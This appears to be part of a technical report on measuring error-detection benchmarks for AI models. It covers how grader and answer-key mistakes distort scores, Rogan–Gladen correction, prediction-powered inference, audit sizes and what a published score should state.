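Regrading with a model from another family can reveal verdicts that depend on which model does the grading. But when two models' scores differ by about 20 points, as they did on Kumar and colleagues' news summaries, the true figure could be near either one, and a third model would not establish which. Regrading is most useful for deciding which findings people should read.

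### Whose mistake was it?

When a detector gets no credit for a finding, the fault may lie with the detector, the grader or the answer key. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorted rejected answers by the source of the error. The automatic graders of four physics benchmarks had rejected 250 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 502 answers. Physics PhD students reviewed each rejected answer together with the question and the reference solution. They recorded a benchmark error if the question or reference solution was defective, and otherwise decided whether the model or the grader was wrong.

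| Benchmark | How it grades | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Fixed rules | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Fixed rules | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | Fixed rules and a language model | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | Language model | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The model was at fault in only 12 of the 250 cases (5%). Fixed rules caused most of the grader errors. On one question, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key gave √6P/18. These are equal, but the grader marked the answer wrong. On the two benchmarks that used a language model as the grader, grader errors made up 7 of 120 rejections, and most of the rest came from errors in the questions and keys. One key had an arithmetic error in its last line and gave −√2, instead of 2 − √2, for a ratio that can't be negative.

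The reviewers often disagreed about these labels. Two people reviewed 196 of the answers and gave the same label to 140 (71%), and a third person settled the other 56. Of those 56 disputes, 53 were about whether the question or key was defective, and three were about whether the model or the grader had made the mistake. The reviewers therefore found it much harder to judge the key than to judge whether an answer matched it. They also saw an AI-generated review of each case before choosing a label, which may have steered both towards the same label. The other 54 answers had only one reviewer.

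Nobody reviewed the 252 answers that the graders had accepted, so the audit could raise the model's score but not lower it.

The same sorting works for error reports, and each label calls for a different response. The table applies it to the leakage example.

| Source of the mistake | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | It reports that the same patients appear in both sets, and they don't | Keep the rejection |
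| Grader | It rejects "the scaler is fitted before the split, so test rows influence training" | Record a false rejection, and run a new audit if the grader changes |
| Answer key | The key says the authors scaled the data before the split, but the appendix shows that they did it afterwards | Correct or remove the entry and regrade every detector |

A case can have more than one cause, so the test authors need to decide which takes priority. Ansari and colleagues' rule of checking the key first makes sense here too, because nobody can judge whether a finding matches an error that isn't there. Accepted findings need the same check, because an annotator who only compares the two descriptions won't notice when both are wrong.

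## Correcting a reported score for grader mistakes

Test authors can estimate the true score from the measured one if they know how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. To find this out, they can use a human audit to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

### From the true hit rate to the measured one, and back

Call the detector's true hit rate p, the grader's sensitivity Se and its specificity Sp. The grader gives credit in two situations. In a share Se × p of the documents, the detector found the error and the grader agrees. In a share (1 − Sp) × (1 − p), the detector missed the error and the grader gives credit anyway. The measured hit rate, q, is the sum:

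q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

The formula works for precision too. In the invented test from the start of this report, 20% of the findings are true matches, Se is 0.90 and Sp is 0.95. The formula gives 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.22, which is the share of findings the grader accepted (66 out of 300).

An imperfect grader raises low scores and lowers high ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the true rate at which the two effects cancel out:

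(1 − Sp) ÷ [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)]

For the invented grader, this is 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or 33%. The grader scores a detector too high if its true score is below 33% and too low if it is above.

Solving the first formula for p takes two steps:

q − (1 − Sp) = (Se + Sp − 1)·p

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The paper explains why the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it. In the invented test, the correction gives (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85 = 0.20, the true precision.

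Lee and colleagues tested the correction on language-model graders using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They used a tenth of the human votes as an audit and estimated each chatbot's win rate from a model's verdicts on the rest. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six chatbots, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

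### Correcting a score from FLAWS

GPT 5 had a measured hit rate of 39.1% on the planted errors in FLAWS. In the audit, the grader accepted 62 of 63 true hits and rejected 184 of 190 misses, so Se is 0.984 and Sp is 0.968. The corrected score is:

p = (0.391 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.984 + 0.968 − 1) = 37.7%

The same correction lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 19.8% to 17.5%. The weaker detector loses more because it missed more errors.

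The figure of 37.7% assumes that error rates from the audit also hold for GPT 5 on the whole benchmark. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- **The audit pooled five detectors.** GPT 5 wrote some of the longest reports, which attract more false acceptances. If the grader credited GPT 5's misses twice as often as the pooled rate, the corrected score would be 35.6%.
- **It left out the 32 disputed cases.** Suppose the grader accepted half of them. If a third person had ruled that all 32 were misses, the corrected score would be 33.0%. If all 32 were hits, it would be 45.5%.
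- **It pooled two graders.** Gemini was the grader for about half of the errors in the audit but 63% of those in the benchmark.

The error rates also apply only to the audited score, which counted up to ten findings. Applying them to hit rates for the first finding alone would lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 5.2% to 2.1%. That correction would be too large, because the grader makes fewer false acceptances when it checks one finding instead of ten.

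### How the audit widens the interval

Se and Sp are themselves estimates, so the corrected score needs a wider interval than the measured one. Let n be the number of graded documents, m₁ the number of true hits in the audit and m₀ the number of misses. The standard error of the corrected score is:

√[ q(1 − q)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

The first term comes from the limited number of documents and the other two from the limited size of the audit. For GPT 5's score on the 713 errors in FLAWS, the results are:

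| Score | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 39.1% | 35.5% to 42.7% |
| Corrected, treating Se and Sp as exact | 37.7% | 34.0% to 41.5% |
| Corrected, with the audit's uncertainty | 37.7% | 33.5% to 42.0% |

Even the last interval is too narrow, because it treats the 253 audited cases as independent when they involve only 57 planted errors. Test authors can account for the dependence with a bootstrap, which recalculates the score many times on random resamples of whole papers. The interval also does not account for the disputed cases.

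A small audit can make the correction almost useless when the true rate is low. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. The estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If that one person had tested negative, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%.

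### When the correction fails

The correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, called *Youden's J*. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts misses as often as hits. When J is 0, the verdicts contain no information about the true score and the formula is undefined.

The correction is unstable when J is close to 0, because small chance differences in the measured score then cause large differences in the corrected score. Suppose Se is 0.6 and Sp is 0.5, so J is 0.1. A measured score of 52% is corrected to 20%, and a measured score of 54% is corrected to 40%.

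The formula can also give an impossible negative score when the measured score is lower than the grader's estimated false-acceptance rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to check whether recommended items were in a catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue were negative. The specificity for that catalogue was estimated from three human labels. Test authors can report a negative result as zero, but they should first check whether the audit was too small or came from a different kind of report.

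If a grader accepts nothing, q is zero and the correction formula can't give a rate above zero, however low the grader's sensitivity is. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic check on AI agents that handle customers' transactions flagged no defects in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23.

### Why comparisons are more fragile

A comparison can go wrong even if the grader is good, because it may make more mistakes with one detector than with the other. Suppose that two detectors both find 30% of the known errors and that the grader's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. It falsely accepts 3% of detector A's misses and 15% of detector B's, perhaps because B writes longer reports. The measured scores are:

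A: 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.03 × 0.70 = 30.6%

B: 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 39.0%

Detector B's apparent 8.4-point lead is false, and a larger test would only make it look more certain. With 1,000 documents, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 4 points.

Correcting both scores with the same error rates makes the problem worse. If an audit pools equal numbers of misses from the two detectors, the measured false-acceptance rate is 9%.

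| Score | Detector A | Detector B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 |
| Measured | 30.6% | 39.0% | 8.4 points |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 25.1% | 34.9% | 9.8 points |
| Corrected with each detector's own error rates | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 |

The pooled correction subtracts the same amount from both scores and then divides by J, which is less than 1. This always widens the gap between the scores without changing their order.

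Fiedler (2026) reports an extreme case from real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, where correcting for grader mistakes made a comparison between two models less accurate. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from a test with known answers, and a third model, Mistral Large, graded them. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same grader error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points that excluded its true lead.

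The grader in that test was very poor, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. J in the FLAWS audit was 0.95, so a shared correction there would widen gaps by only about 5%. But one detector can still falsely appear to lead another when J is high, as in the invented example, where J is 0.92 for detector A and 0.80 for detector B.

### Auditing each detector separately

The remedy is to estimate Se and Sp separately for each detector, which takes many more human labels. To measure a false-acceptance rate of 15% to within 5 percentage points, people would have to label about 196 misses. If a detector has a hit rate of 30%, they would have to audit about 280 of its reports to find that many misses, or about 1,400 reports for five such detectors. The FLAWS audit covered 285 identifications, or 57 per detector.

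The FLAWS audit included about 38 agreed misses per detector, too few to rule out unequal error rates. One false acceptance among 38 is a rate of 2.6%, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 13.5%, so an audit of that size could easily fail to distinguish detector A from detector B.

Separate corrections can also be too imprecise to use. When Fiedler corrected Gemma and Qwen separately, with twice as many human labels, the estimated difference was close to zero but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Fiedler recommends checking the difference in J between the compared models before using a shared correction. If the interval for that difference excludes zero, that is a strong warning against sharing, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, especially if the audit was small. In the same study's maths test, the two models were almost equally accurate and this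 check looked favourable, but the shared correction still produced a confident false difference.

If test authors can collect only a limited number of labels, they should collect them for the detectors whose ranking matters most. They don't need 280 labels per detector to show that one with a measured score of 60% beats one with 20%, unless the grader is extremely uneven.

### Mistakes in one direction can reverse a comparison

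A strict grader can also rank detectors in the wrong order, even if it never accepts a wrong finding. Suppose detector A finds 40% of the errors and detector B finds 35%. The grader accepts 95% of B's correct findings but only 70% of A's, because A uses unusual wording. The measured scores are then 28% for A and 33% for B, so B ranks higher even though it finds fewer errors.

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) found a reversal of this kind in question-answering tests. They compared rules for estimating how likely a model's answer is to be correct. One used the model's stated confidence, and others adjusted it. They scored each rule by the average squared difference between its estimate and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

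The best rules were first chosen using exact text matching to decide which answers were correct. On 141 new answers, text matching put the chosen rules 0.239 ahead of the model's stated confidence. When people judged the same answers, the rules were 0.103 behind it. Text matching had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones.

For example, the model gave a correct answer with a stated confidence of 1.00, which an adjusted rule lowered to 0.72. If the grader accepts the answer, the squared error is 0 for the stated confidence and 0.28², or 0.08, for the adjusted rule. If the grader wrongly rejects it, the errors become 1 and 0.72², or 0.52. The adjusted rule then has the lower error, as the less confident rule does whenever the grader rejects a correct answer.

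The reversal was weaker on a second set of questions. The chosen rule still did better under text matching, but under human labels it was only 0.017 worse, with an interval that included zero. The study compares confidence rules, not error detectors, but an error-detection test could be distorted in the same way if the grader's mistakes mainly affected one detector.

### Combining many automatic verdicts with a few human labels

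*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the score without estimating Se and Sp. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any study that has many machine predictions and a few reliable measurements. For a hit rate, the estimate is:

the grader's hit rate on the unlabelled reports + the average of (human label − grader's verdict) on the labelled reports

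Human labels and grader verdicts are 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The second term measures how far the grader's score is from the human score, and adding it removes the grader's bias.

Suppose the grader credits 390 of 1,000 reports, or 39%. People label another 100 reports, chosen at random from the same detector's output, and the grader grades those too:

| | People say "found" | People say "missed" | Total |
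|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Grader rejects | 1 | 59 | 60 |
| Total | 33 | 67 | 100 |

On the labelled reports, people credit 33 and the grader 40, so the average difference is −7 points. The estimate is 39% − 7%, or 32%. Its standard error is:

√[ variance of (human label − verdict)/100 + variance of the verdicts/1,000 ]

The table compares this with the other ways of using the same data. PPI++, the tuned version, multiplies the grader's contribution by the number that makes the interval narrowest, about 0.71 here.

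| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 39.0% | ±3.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 33.0% | ±9.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 31.8% | ±7.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 32.0% | ±6.5 points |
| PPI++ | 32.3% | ±5.8 points |

The estimate from the grader alone has the narrowest margin of error because that margin doesn't account for the grader's bias. With prediction-powered inference, the 100 human labels give about the same precision as 200 would on their own.

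### When the automatic verdicts help

Prediction-powered inference is not always more precise than the human labels alone, as Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. With a very large number of automatic verdicts, it helps only if the differences between human labels and verdicts vary less than the human labels do:

variance of (human label − verdict) < p(1 − p)

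If false acceptances and false rejections are about equally common, the left side is the share of reports on which the grader and people disagree. A detector with a true hit rate of 30% has a right side of 0.21, so a grader that disagrees with people on 10% of reports is useful. At a hit rate of 5%, the right side is 0.0475. The invented grader, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, then gives a left side of 0.051, so using it makes the estimate less precise. PPI++ avoids most of this loss of precision by giving a poor grader little weight.

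The Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone only if the grader is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues derive a condition which implies that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even with unlimited automatic verdicts. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples unless the grader is perfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of them as human labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference. But the standard formula applied to the same 41 to 49 human labels alone gives intervals only 23 to 26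 points wide. The graders, with a J of 0.14 to 0.46, were too inaccurate to add useful information.

Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it allows the share of hits to differ between the audit and the test. For example, if 50% of the reports in an older audit were hits and the new detector finds 30%, the correction remains valid as long as Se and Sp haven't changed. Prediction-powered inference would generally be biased in this case, because it requires labelled reports drawn at random from the ones it is scoring. It also requires a grader that wasn't tuned on those labels.

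For a new test, it is usually better to audit a random sample for each detector and use PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful for published results like those from FLAWS, where readers have the audit counts but not the individual labels. Applying prediction-powered inference to another detector's labels doesn't remove the need for separate audits. Fiedler shows that the formula must then reduce to the Rogan–Gladen correction to remain unbiased, and so also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for both detectors.

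Neither method makes a comparison reliable when the grader is very poor. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

Human labels also need to match the unit of the score. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) deals with a mismatch in search engines, where people rate single documents but the score describes a whole page of results. In an error-detection test, people may label single findings while the score counts papers. The simplest solution is to have people label every finding that counts towards the score in each sampled report, then record whether the report contains a hit.

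### What a published score should state

Fiedler's checklist for reporting model-graded scores includes the correction method, the audit design, the grader's error rates and the meaning of the interval. Anyone reporting an error-detection test should also give the match criterion and explain how they handled disputes. The table shows one way to report these details for the example with 1,000 unlabelled reports.

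| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What the score measures | The share of papers in which one of the first ten findings names the known error |
| How the grader decides | The match criterion, the full instructions, and the versions of the model and answer key |
| The measured score | 39.0% of 1,000 reports |
| How the audit worked | Two people labelled 100 more reports from this detector, chosen at random, without seeing the verdicts |
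| What happened to disputes | They disagreed on seven reports; a third person decided, and all seven stayed in the audit |
| The four audit counts | 32 correct acceptances, 8 false acceptances, 1 false rejection and 59 correct rejections |
| The corrected score | 32.0% by prediction-powered inference, with a 95% interval of 25.5% to 38.5% |
| What the interval covers | The choice of reports and the size of the audit, but not changes between runs of the grader |
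| How comparisons work | Each detector has its own audit, and each difference has its own interval, calculated on the same papers |

Test authors should choose the correction method before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that favours their detector. If the audit is too small to support a correction, they should publish the measured score, label it as uncorrected and include the four counts. Readers can then correct the score themselves, as they can for FLAWS.
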